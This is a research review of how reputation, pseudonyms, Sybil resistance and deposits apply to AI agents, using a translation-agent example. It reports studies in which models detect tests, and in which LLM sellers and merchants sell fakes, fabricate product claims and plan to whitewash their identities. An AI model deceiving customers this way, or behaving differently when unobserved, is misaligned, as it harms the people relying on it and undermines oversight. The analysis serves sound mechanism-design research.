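| Recovery | Whether it returns to its role after a misleading instruction and a correction | 1 of 5 |

These results look worse than they are. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and Perrier and Bennett say that a less strict measure might have given it some credit for identifiability. The agent could also plan well after failing to state its name and role. The failure on consistency is more worrying, because it came in the experiment designed to test consistency. An exporter should care whether a translation agent translates "within 60 days" the same way each time, even if it needn't care how consistently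 the agent describes itself.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes weak persistence, in which each part of an agent's identity is present at some point, from strong persistence, in which all the parts are present at once. The translation agent might recall at one moment that the contracts are secret and at another that its dictionary is an outside service, but to keep the contracts confidential, it must recall both facts at once.

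### Records built on small or observed jobs

An agent's behaviour can also depend on whether it takes a job to be a test or real work. Recent system cards report models that show signs of detecting when they are being tested. A customer can no longer assume that such models behave the same on real work as they do in tests, though this doesn't prove that they behave worse.

Suppose that 180 of the translation agent's 200 clean jobs were trials or small orders that customers checked closely, and 20 were ordinary confidential contracts. If the agent treats all jobs alike, all 200 count, and the estimate for the next contract is 99.5%. If it might treat them differently, it is safer to count only the 20 contracts, which gives 21/22, or 95.5%. Passing more trials wouldn't raise that figure. A newcomer's 33 flawless trial jobs are therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies.

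Customers could get better evidence by checking a random share of ordinary jobs after delivery, whatever their size, because the checked jobs would then be a fair sample of the rest. Miao and colleagues caution that the usefulness of model audits also depends on whether the audited requests represent ordinary service.

### What one copy reveals about another

In one respect software is easier to judge than a person, because copies of a model resemble each other far more than two translators do. When Miao and colleagues compared a model's new answers with its stored answers, the average p-value was between 0.5 and 0.6, about what chance alone would produce if nothing had changed. But the tasks were picking numbers and colours, which is very different from translating contracts, so this is only limited evidence about how alike the copies would be on real jobs.

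Pooling the records of several copies can work even if the copies don't give identical answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. This randomness does no harm if every copy has the same chance of failing, because the pooled record estimates that chance.

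Losing a record to an update is less of a problem for popular agents, because the new version can earn its own within a day if customers pool their results. Fifty copies of the translation agent, each doing four contracts a day, would finish 200 in that time.

Customers can pool results from copies of an agent if the copies run the same configuration and do similar jobs. Copies that keep notes on different customers gradually become different agents. To judge an agent's Portuguese, customers can also pool results from other bureaus' agents that run the same model, but they can't do this to judge how well it keeps information confidential.

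The failures must also be independent, and this is where copies do worse than people. If the model misreads a certain kind of clause, all fifty copies misread it. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two jobs. Then *n* jobs are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 200 jobs are worth about 18, and no number of jobs is ever worth more than 20. Pooling is therefore good for measuring common mistakes but poor for ruling out a rare fault that all the copies share.

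*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) describes a system that records how reliable each agent is and which agents tend to be right or wrong together, and gradually forgets old results. In a test where the reliable agent changed, the system raised one small model's accuracy in choosing which agent to trust from 46% to 71%. But it works only if it learns after each task which agents were right.

### An agent with 200 clean jobs changes its model

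Suppose the translation agent has 200 clean jobs when the bureau announces a new model. Customers could keep the full record, give it a tenth of its weight, or discard it. The Beta formula would then estimate the chance that the next job is clean at 201/202 (99.5%), 21/22 (95.5%) or 1/2 (50%), respectively.

In the earlier case, the exporter gains $20 from a good job and loses $1,000 after recourse from a bad one, so it needs a success rate of 98.0%. This example assumes that each time the exporter declines to use the agent, another customer gives the agent a less risky job and publishes the result. If the exporter counts the agent's record in full, it keeps using the agent. If it counts the record at a tenth, it waits for 29 more clean jobs, and if it discards the record, it waits for 49.

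The new model might be worse, with a success rate of 90%, and the exporter would lose $82 per job on average. Or it might be better, at 99.9%, and the exporter would earn about $19 per job.

| Treatment of the record | Average cost if the new model is worse | Cost if it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | About $3,500 | Nothing |
| Count it at a tenth | About $40 | About $550 in missed gains |
| Discard it | About $5 | About $930 in missed gains |

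If the model is worse, keeping the full record does a lot of harm because the 200 old successes outweigh the new failures. The exporter typically sees four bad jobs before the estimate falls below 98.0%, which takes about 42 jobs on average. If the record is given a tenth of its weight, a model that succeeds on 90% of jobs has only a 5% chance of completing 29 in a row without a failure, and one failure after that is usually enough to make the exporter stop.

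In this example, giving the record a tenth of its original weight is better than keeping it at full weight if the chance that the new model is worse exceeds about 14%. Discarding the record is better still only if that chance exceeds about 92%, so it is rarely worthwhile unless the exporter has strong reason to expect a worse model. For easier jobs, a discount may do no harm. If a bad brochure costs $100, the exporter needs only 83.3% reliability, so an agent at 95.5% can keep working without interruption.

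The bureau could reduce its uncertainty about the new model by running both models on the same saved jobs. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests, *D*, on which two successive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. If the bureau scores each job as a success or a failure, the new model's success rate can't be more than *D* below the old one's on jobs of that kind. With an old rate of 99.5% and a *D* of 1%, the new rate is at least 98.5%, which is enough for the exporter. It may be higher, because some of the differences may be improvements.

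All these costs depend on customers noticing every failure. Suppose the failures are leaks and customers notice only one in ten. A model that leaks on 10% of jobs would then appear to fail on 1%, which is within the exporter's limit. An exporter that kept the old record would probably never stop using the agent, and would go on losing $82 a job. A discount would hardly help, since the model would have a 75% chance of getting through 29 jobs without a visible leak, and a 61% chance of getting through 49. Taking the names and prices out of the contracts would protect the exporter better than any discount.

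## Whether a bad record can be shed and a good one forged

Discounting an old record doesn't help if the bureau can escape 20 complaints by taking a new name, or write 200 good ratings itself. Both tricks depend on how easily it can get another name. Economists and computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed.

### The dues that newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible when anyone can change names. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round. Each player takes part for a limited time and can return under a new name at any time. Each also has a small chance of cheating by mistake.

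Other players can't punish a cheat that has changed its name, and they can't tell it from an honest newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, making them "pay their dues". A cheat that changes its name then has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing) can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one.

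The possibility of mistakes matters to the result. If nobody ever made mistakes, players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone as soon as anyone cheated, and the threat alone would keep newcomers honest. With even one mistake in a thousand dealings, carrying out that threat would soon end all cooperation.

The dues deter cheating only if they exceed what cheating brings in. Suppose the bureau could sell a customer's price list for €2,000 but would then need a new name. If newcomers have to charge €41 less than the usual price on each of their first 50 jobs, the dues come to €2,050 and the sale no longer pays. But every honest newcomer also gives up €2,050. Unpaid trial jobs deter software much less than they deter people. At ten cents of computing each, the 33 flawless trials that the exporter requires for contracts would cost an agent €3.30.

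Marketplaces can replace dues with an entry fee, which lets customers trust newcomers from the start but keeps out honest operators that expect to earn less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick also discuss free names that their holders can't replace. An intermediary would give each person one name per marketplace, using encryption that prevents it from learning which name belongs to whom. Ford and Strauss (2008) blame most failures of accountability online on disposable identities rather than anonymity. They suggest "pseudonym parties", where everyone who turns up in person gets one pseudonym. A bureau's owner could then stay anonymous but couldn't start again with a clean record.

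### One party with many names

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, introduced the term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as many in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He considered a network of computers that communicate only by exchanging messages, with no central authority to verify identities. One computer could test whether 50 names belong to 50 different computers by sending each name a puzzle that takes a whole computer to solve. But a party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could pass under all 50 names. If the puzzles arrived at different times, it could solve them one after another and pass under any number of names. Accepting new names on the recommendation of already accepted participants also fails once the attacker controls enough accepted names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except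 under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

Fake names would do no harm if their ratings had no effect on anyone's score. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that a large class of reputation systems can't achieve this. They treat the participants and their ratings of each other as a fixed network. A reputation function computes scores from this network, and it is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are, as with an ordinary average rating.

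No useful symmetric function resists Sybil attacks. Suppose a mediocre bureau joins a market of 1,000 participants, creates 1,000 fake ones, and has them rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The network now consists of two identical halves, and a symmetric function gives both the same scores. The bureau therefore controls a fake agent that scores as high as the market's best real one.

The solution is to give up symmetry and compute the scores from one participant's point of view. Say the exporter trusts a shipping company up to 5 points, and the shipping company trusts the translation agent up to 3. If each link limits how much trust can pass along it, at most 3 points can reach the agent, however many fake customers praise it. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows are safe from Sybil attacks. But an exporter with no chain of acquaintances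 leading to the agent learns nothing about it.

Their proof also covers only a fixed network. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) propose stricter requirements to prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks in systems where participants do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks.

Authenticating a scarce real-world identity removes one assumption from each of these results.

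| Result | Main assumptions | Assumption that a scarce identity removes |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Resnick: newcomers must pay dues | Many players in random pairs, limited lifetimes, occasional mistakes, free changes of name | Free changes of name |
| Douceur: one party can pose as many | Contact only through messages, unequal resources, no central authority | No central authority |
| Cheng and Friedman: no symmetric score resists Sybils | A fixed network, scores that ignore who the participants are, free creation of fake participants | Free creation of fake participants |

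Anyone can generate a new key pair, so a certificate helps here only if it ties the key to something scarce. Company registrations are scarcer but still fairly cheap. If a shell company costs €200, the bureau can start over ten times for the price of one stolen price list. Even if identities are scarce, the bureau can still pay 200 real people to praise its agent.

### When a better record makes cheating more tempting

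An agent with a good record has more to lose from cheating, but it can also steal more because customers entrust more to it. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta and colleagues, works out which effect is stronger.

Let *v* be the value that customers entrust to an agent in each period, which rises with its reputation. An honest agent earns a fee *f*, a fixed share of *v*. A cheating agent takes a share θ of *v* once and then starts again under a new name. The weight β, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a euro in the next period compared with a euro now. If records change so slowly that *v* stays practically constant, honest work is worth

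*fv* + β*fv* + β²*fv* + … = *fv* / (1 − β).

Cheating is worth θ*v* plus the value of a new start, *N*, which is negative if a new name costs more than it will bring in. *N* doesn't depend on *v*, because the new name begins with the same thin record however good the old one was. The temptation to cheat is the difference between the two:

θ*v* + *N* − *fv* / (1 − β) = [θ − *f* / (1 − β)] × *v* + *N*.

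A better reputation raises *v*, so it increases the temptation to cheat if θ is greater than *f* / (1 − β). With a fee of 5% and β = 0.9, the threshold is 50%, so an agent that could take 80% of the value becomes more tempted as its reputation improves. With β = 0.98, the threshold is 250%, and a better reputation always reduces the temptation because an agent can't steal more than 100% of what it holds.

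The threshold shows only whether the temptation to cheat rises or falls as reputation grows. Whether cheating is profitable also depends on *N*. This example keeps the 5% fee and β = 0.9, and assumes that a new agent attracts €400 of business per period.

If an agent can take 80% of the money entrusted to it and a new name costs €600, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation. But the new name would earn only €20 per period from then on, which is worth €180 today, so *N*, the new name's value minus its cost, is −€420. Cheating therefore pays only for agents entrusted with more than €1,400 per period.

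If an agent can take only 30% of the money entrusted to it but a new name costs €80, the temptation to cheat falls as its reputation grows. Cheating still pays for every agent entrusted with less than €1,400, so a good reputation restrains only the larger agents. An agent with €400 of business can steal €120, buy a new name and repeat this every period, which leaves it €40 each time instead of €20 in fees.

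In the exporter's contracts, most of the value entrusted to the bureau is information. If the bureau gets one such job per period, charges €1,400 and holds secrets worth €20,000, its fee is 7% of their value and the threshold is 70%. A competitor might pay €5,000 for the secrets, or 25% of their value, which is below the threshold, so a better reputation should make the bureau more careful. But this assumes that the bureau loses its reputation if it leaks. Its honest work is worth €14,000, so if customers notice only one leak in ten, the bureau loses an average of €1,400 per leak and gains €5,000.

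In simulations by Gatta and colleagues, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when an agent could keep its old name with a lower score than when it had to start again. A marketplace that removes proven cheats therefore deters cheating more than one that only lets their average ratings fall.

### What a stake changes

Now suppose the agent has to deposit a share *s* of the value entrusted to it and loses the deposit if it cheats. Tying up the money costs an honest agent a fraction *a* of the deposit in every period, because it could have earned a return elsewhere. A better reputation then increases the temptation if

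(θ − *s*)(1 − β) > *f* − *as*.

With θ = 80%, β = 0.9 and a 5% fee, the left side without a stake is 8% and the right side is 5%, so the temptation to cheat rises with reputation. A 40% stake with a capital cost of 2% lowers the left side to 4% and the right side to 4.2%, which is just enough to reverse the direction. Any stake below 37.5% would be too small. In the example where a new name costs €600, the 40% stake also makes cheating unprofitable at every level of business.

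A stake can backfire when capital is expensive. An agent that cheats loses each extra euro of stake once, but an honest agent pays *a* on it every period, which adds up to *a* / (1 − β), where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.98 and *a* = 3%, that is €1.50, so a larger stake reduces the return to honest work by more than the return to cheating. For an agent with a lot of business, it therefore increases the temptation to cheat.

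Even so, Gatta and colleagues show that when records change very slowly, raising the stake never makes cheating profitable where it wasn't before, as long as the capital cost *a* is below the fee *f*. If *a* is above *f*, this guarantee no longer holds, because a large stake can make honest work lose money. With a 5% fee and a 7% capital cost, for example, an 80% stake costs 5.6% of the entrusted value, which is more than the fee.

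I expect the backfiring case to be uncommon, because an operator that can earn 3% per period elsewhere should discount its future income at about the same rate, which would put β near 0.97 instead of 0.98. Backfiring is more likely where a market demands deposits in its own volatile currency. Markets can lower the cost of deposits by paying interest on them. But in the model, even a stake that deters theft makes extra business less profitable, so honest agents put no more effort into quality than before and may put in less.

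### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a good place to look for these problems, since its names and ratings cost almost nothing. The standard has three registries:

- **The Identity Registry** gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its description and the addresses of its services. The owner can transfer the token, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good record along with its name.
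- **The Reputation Registry** stores ratings, each with a number and up to two labels that the reviewer chooses freely. Any account can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible.
- **The Validation Registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The study covers only two of the three registries because the Validation Registry wasn't running yet.

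| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

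Most of the 173,473 registrations were therefore not usable agents. More than half of those on Ethereum had no file. Across the three blockchains, 49,187 agents had the same one-line description of a trading agent, and almost all of them were on BNB Smart Chain.

Scores were easy to move because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and summarises ratings by their plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this trick but not manipulation in general. To raise an average from *m* to a target *t* when an agent has *n* ratings, an attacker needs

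*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs only one more to reach 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one perfect rating was enough to reach 90, at the cost of a single transaction fee. On Base, the median agent with payments that the researchers could trace had received only $0.70, but even that was 259 times the cost of the attack.

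A new wallet needs money before it can pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing each reviewer's first deposit back to its source. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, leaving out smart contracts. A shared source is evidence of common control but not proof. Two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could look related unless the analysis filtered out the exchange's wallets. A careful attacker could also avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source.

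Some of the groups are hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Most of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the 80 then had no further activity.

The manipulation on Ethereum was more selective. Customers are most likely to choose agents with a valid file and a declared service, and flagged reviewers had rated 81% of such agents that had any ratings. When these agents also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points.

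The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. Only 21,872 addresses had written the 505,567 ratings, and a single address had written every rating on Gnosis, one of the 16.

These findings describe registries in their first months, when anyone could register or leave a rating for a transaction fee and little money was at stake, so they don't show that ratings of agents fail everywhere. Shen and colleagues think many registrations may have come from people hoping for free tokens. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score. A marketplace that identifies its operators and accepts ratings only from paying customers removes much of what made these attacks cheap, and eBay's ratings were informative under roughly those conditions. But Xiong and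 colleagues expect similar trouble in any open registry that neither requires evidence of real dealings nor limits the weight of each rating.

### Making ratings and names cost something

One fix that Xiong and colleagues recommend is to tie each rating to a verifiable payment or task. On all three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings referred to neither. The registry would have to check the payment, because reviewers can write anything in the optional payment field. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that declared a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

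Real payments can also move the same money repeatedly. Shen and colleagues examined 432,913 payments on Base made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of its request. The payments totaled only $130,171, and about four-fifths of that moved on one day in December 2025. That day, somebody sent $9,997 through a chain of wallets that kept splitting it in half, and at least 42% of the day's total was the same money counted again.

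A bureau that hires its own agent loses only the transaction costs and the marketplace's commission. If the commission is 5%, a forged record of 249 jobs at $100 each costs $1,245 in commission. Under the earlier decision rule, the exporter would risk $5,000 on that record, so one theft could more than cover the cost of the forgery. A higher commission would make forgery more expensive, but honest customers would pay it too.

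Xiong and colleagues therefore also suggest that the registry use the median rating instead of the average, limit how much one reviewer or funder can influence a score, and make that influence more expensive as the value at stake rises. These measures would make manipulation harder, but a limit per funder works only if the registry can identify the funder.

Charging for names would have to deter two kinds of mass registration. On BNB Smart Chain, Shen and colleagues found 264,877 addresses with an average of 1.2 agents each, a pattern that a limit per address would not stop. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. Requiring every address to belong to a different person would not stop this, since one person can register dozens of agents from one address. Shen and colleagues say that registration fees would also fail to stop mass registration from a single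 address, but I think a high enough fee per agent should reduce both kinds. A modest fee may not, given that Ethereum was by far the most expensive of the 16 blockchains to register on and still had the third-highest number of registrations.

Giving the scarce name to the operator instead of the agent would avoid much of this, since the bureau could run fifty agents for one fee. The bureau could still sell the name, so customers would have to know when a name had been sold.

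### Limiting the loss from fake names

*AgentValve* instead assumes that fake identities exist and proposes a way to limit the losses they cause. Its protocol uses the same idea as Cheng and Friedman's flow-based scores, but measures trust as an amount of money. If the exporter trusts the shipping company up to €500 and the shipping company trusts the translation agent up to €300, the exporter can pay the agent up to €300 through that chain.

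Each payment reserves the trust it uses, so nobody else can rely on the same €300 at the same time. If the exporter is satisfied, the reservation ends and the exporter gains a direct link to the agent, equal in value to the payment. If the exporter complains, the trust used for the payment is permanently lost.

A fraudster can create any number of fake agents and have them trust each other without limit. But every payment from an honest customer to one of them must cross a link from an honest agent to a fraudulent one. If those links add up to €20, honest customers can have at most €20 at risk at any one time. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible loss stayed at this limit. It grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler rules, based on total ratings or total payments.

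The limit depends on a few honest participants that extend the first trust. A new provider can buy an initial link from one of them for a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so an attacker that wants €20 of trust must pay €20. Attackers can also pose as customers and complain falsely to use up trust between honest agents. The protocol limits this damage by restricting the length of each chain. With at most six links, attackers can destroy at most €5 of trust for every euro they have paid to honest agents.

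Authorising an ordinary payment on Ethereum would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 if the customer already trusts the provider directly. Finding a chain of trust to a stranger is harder. In a network of 1,055 participants built from real Ethereum transactions, the protocol could authorise 50% of the sampled payments at its loosest settings, and for 44% no chain between the two parties had enough trust. In a denser simulated market with 8,192 participants, nearly all payments went through when the protocol could split them among several chains of trust.

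AgentValve limits how much customers can lose at any one moment, but not over time. If a customer doesn't notice a fraud, such as a leak, before the feedback deadline, the protocol releases the reserved trust and the fraudster can use it again. The limit also covers payments, not information, so it could cap what the exporter pays for the translation at €1,400 while the contracts the exporter sends are worth €20,000 to a thief.

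## Whether AI agents act well on identity and reputation

A bad rating or a forfeited deposit deters an AI agent only if the agent, or whoever runs it, takes the loss into account. A translator's record protects the exporter only if the exporter's purchasing agent uses it when choosing a translator. Several groups tested both conditions in 2026 by having language models trade, negotiate and solve problems together in simulations.

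### Sellers that can lie about quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A seller could make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2, and could advertise either as good. Products advertised as good had a fixed price of $8, and the rest had a fixed price of $3. An honest seller earned $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one, but a seller that advertised a poor product as good earned $6, and the buyer lost $4.

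Buyers rated each purchase, and everyone could see a seller's totals. In a second version of the market, sellers could also attach a warrant, an $8 deposit that went to the buyer if the product wasn't as advertised. The buyer had to pay $1 to claim it. A seller caught with a warranted fake lost $2 on the sale.

| Average per run (five runs each) | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
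| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Fakes sold | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

These results are evidence for deposits, but they provide little evidence about ratings, because both versions had ratings. The ratings also didn't affect how much a seller sold, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did.

A seller that cared only about profit would therefore have sold nothing but fakes. Each seller could spend $18 a round, enough for nine fakes, so ten such sellers would have earned $5,400 per run. With ratings only, GPT-4o's sellers earned less than a quarter of that, and less than the $1,600 they could have made by honestly selling only good products. Their instructions told them to maximise profit but also warned that some products might not sell, so they may have been protecting their ratings, wrongly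 treating them as important. GPT-4o may also tend to avoid lying, or be bad at working out what is most profitable. Running the experiment without ratings would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

The averages also suggest that buyers never collected a deposit. An honest sale benefits both sides equally, but a fake leaves the seller $10 better off than the buyer unless the buyer claims the deposit. Fourteen unpunished fakes would put the sellers $140 ahead, exactly the gap in the table. So the deposits seem to have deterred sellers without being collected. The remaining fakes probably had no warrant, or their buyers didn't claim. Lei and colleagues point out that a liar would do best to sell without a warrant, since buyers bought everything anyway.

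Before the sellers acted, the researchers also asked them about their plans. In the market with only ratings, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when ratings would no longer matter. In 63% of cases, sellers intended to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity. These plans are weaker evidence than actions, and the questions may have given sellers the ideas. Lei and colleagues report that sellers did return under new identities, but the experiment had no comparison market where this was impossible, so it doesn't show how much harm this whitewashing did.

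In further runs, sellers received messages about higher fees, a price war or debts, and could talk to each other. Even without warrants, they sold surprisingly few fakes, averaging under ten per run. The difference from the main experiment may be due to the conversations, which sellers could not have there. Warrants reduced the number of fakes to zero under higher fees and to one under debts. In the price war, sellers still averaged eight fakes with warrants, only slightly fewer than the 9.8 with ratings alone.

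Unlike in the cases above, an exporter who has a contract translated may never find out whether the work was good. Erlei and Meub simulated a market in which language-model agents sell expert services with this problem. The market had reputation but, according to Lei and colleagues, no warrants.

### Merchants that watch their own star rating

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a market in which ratings did affect sales. Thirty merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each saw its rivals' listings and its own star rating, and could invent features, for example by claiming that a product was organic. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of a merchant's added claims that the product's record didn't support. They tested four models over 30 versions of the market, each lasting six rounds.

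When the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were still false. Warning them that lying would damage their reputation helped with some models. When the instructions stressed winning at all costs, the warning lowered the fabrication rate to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate stayed at 81% for Gemma 3 and 72% for Llama 3.3.

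The platform couldn't check merchants' claims, so it relied on complaints. It ignored complaints up to roughly the rate an honest merchant would get by mistake, and lowered the merchant's rating for any above that. It also penalised highly rated merchants more per complaint, assuming that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but lost 4% of them under the Beta formula, which makes no allowance for mistaken complaints.

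Lower ratings alone barely changed what merchants wrote. Among merchants given a neutral prompt to reflect, fabrication was about the same with or without the rating penalty. It fell only when a merchant whose rating had dropped received a note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. When merchants also kept this lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the memory, merchants started fabricating again as soon as their ratings recovered.

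Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, since they lied freely when lying had no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales. But the wording of the note may explain much of the change. In a variant where the note appeared every round, merchants became honest even when lying had no penalty. A cleaner test would send the same note at the same times to merchants whose ratings hadn't fallen.

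Either way, a marketplace can't assume that an agent will see its rating drop and work out why. Ratings will probably have to influence the agent's behavior through its operator instead.

The threat of a penalty alone seemed to work on GPT-4o's sellers, which is harder to explain. In the merchants' market, fabrication stayed near 50% even though every round included an explanation that false claims lower reputation and then sales. One possible reason is that a seller can weigh an $8 deposit against a $6 profit, whereas a lower rating reduces sales later and by an unknown amount. The models also differed. All of them were well behind the best available by late 2026, and a stronger model might be quicker to see both how a bad rating reduces sales and how to avoid one.

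### Knowing whom to distrust

Language models can also be poor judges of sellers. Yang and colleagues showed four models the same product in two listings, one honest and one with invented features. When the false listing had only one invented feature, Gemma chose it 80% of the time and the other three models chose it at least 95% of the time. This was reasonable, since the models couldn't check the claims and had no ratings to consult, a situation in which a track record is supposed to help.

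*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents act well on identity and reputation. Five agents negotiated over projects, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but the other four could always outvote that agent with a deal that satisfied them all. The same five agents met for 20 negotiations, and the researchers repeated this series ten times for each set of conditions.

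Agents forgot each negotiation once it was over and kept only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. They updated these scores in one of three ways:

- The agent counted good and bad acts, and the Beta formula turned the counts into a score.
- The agent rated the others on five fixed measures, such as how often they cast a decisive vote against a deal.
- The agent chose its own criteria.

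In the main setting, agents identified the saboteur in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth negotiation, whichever method they used. Letting agents choose their own criteria worked best with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the fixed measures worked best with Grok 4.1 Fast, but each was the worst method with the other model. The Beta formula came second with both models and was the only method that stayed above 89% throughout.

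But spotting the saboteur didn't by itself lead to more deals. The figures below are for Grok in the setting with a saboteur, one hard bargainer and three agents that are more agreeable.

| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores without advice | 35.5% |
| Beta scores with advice on using them | 68.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with the same advice | 49.0% |
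| Random scores, with the same advice | 55.5% |

The advice improved outcomes, but only when the scores were informative. To test whether it worked by leading agents to form better scores, the researchers gave agents with advice the scores that agents without advice had formed. These agents reached a deal in 66.0% of negotiations, so nearly all the improvement came from using the same scores better.

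Without advice, agents failed to benefit from what they knew in two ways. Some rejected an acceptable offer from an agent they trusted because they hoped for better terms. Others assumed that the saboteur's opposition would defeat the deal, so they voted against it too, and their votes caused it to fail.

Trust scores didn't help every model. Gemini was generally better than Grok at recognising the saboteur, but trust scores raised its success rate by at most 16 points, while Grok's rose by up to 23. In the setting with two hard bargainers, none of Gemini's gains was statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini already made deals in more than 94% of negotiations without trust scores, which left little room for improvement.

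This suggests that showing the purchasing agent a translator's score isn't enough. It would be safer for the exporter to also give the agent a rule, such as not sending confidential contracts to a translator whose estimate is below 98%, and to have ordinary software enforce it.

### Weighting answers by reputation

Software can also apply the reputation scores, so that no language model has to decide how to use them. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that answer the same question. In one of its examples, seven agents correctly give the centre of a circle as (3, −1), while three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). A vote weighted only by past performance could choose the wrong answer.

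MiniRep therefore also checks the current answers. It measures how far they agree, has a small language model assess whether each is right, and looks for signs of manipulation. It limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. This is a sensible use of the model developer's identity, because such agents tend to make the same mistakes.

In tests of MiniRep, groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, worked on 100 tasks from each of three collections. On competition mathematics, groups using MiniRep answered correctly 62.0% of the time under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative, which used the Beta formula. MiniRep had the best result in 84 of 112 attack conditions. On programming it was only 0.2 points ahead, and on labelling emotions it was ahead on one measure and behind on another.

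It also worked fairly well against agents that behaved honestly at first and attacked once they had a good reputation. In eight such tests on programming tasks, it beat every alternative in five and tied for first in two. But all methods worked from the same stored answers, and the agents never debated. The tests also compared whole systems, so they don't separate the effect of using past records from the effects of checking the current answer or limiting copies.

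In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps its own estimates of how reliable the others are and cuts off bad ones without a central registry. They report better results than existing methods on five benchmarks, but their framework also changes how agents find and address each other.

### The missing comparison

The two market experiments, the negotiations and MiniRep all test some use of a record, but none separates the effect of authentication from the effect of reputation.

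| Experiment | Can an agent start afresh? | Is there a version with names but no record? |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Yes | No, both markets show ratings |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No, without the penalty merchants simply keep high ratings |
| Sarker and colleagues | No | Yes, the version without trust scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | In part, since one alternative gives every agent an equal vote |

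In the negotiations without trust scores, agents knew each other's names but remembered nothing, so these negotiations come closest to showing identity without a record. However, the researchers assigned the names, so no agent had to prove who it was and no impostor could get in. The names also didn't identify anyone who could pay for damage.

A better experiment could start from the market with good and poor products and divide the sellers into four groups.

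| | No record shown | Record shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator unknown** | Strangers | Ratings under a pseudonym |
| **Operator verified** | Authentication alone | Authentication and ratings |

A verified operator must have something to lose. Suppose the buyer of a fake has some chance of recovering $8 from the operator, but only if the operator is verified. The seller gains $2 more by selling a fake than by honestly selling a good product, so cheating pays better than honesty if the chance of recovery is below 25%. The experiment should therefore test chances below and above 25%, such as 10% and 50%.

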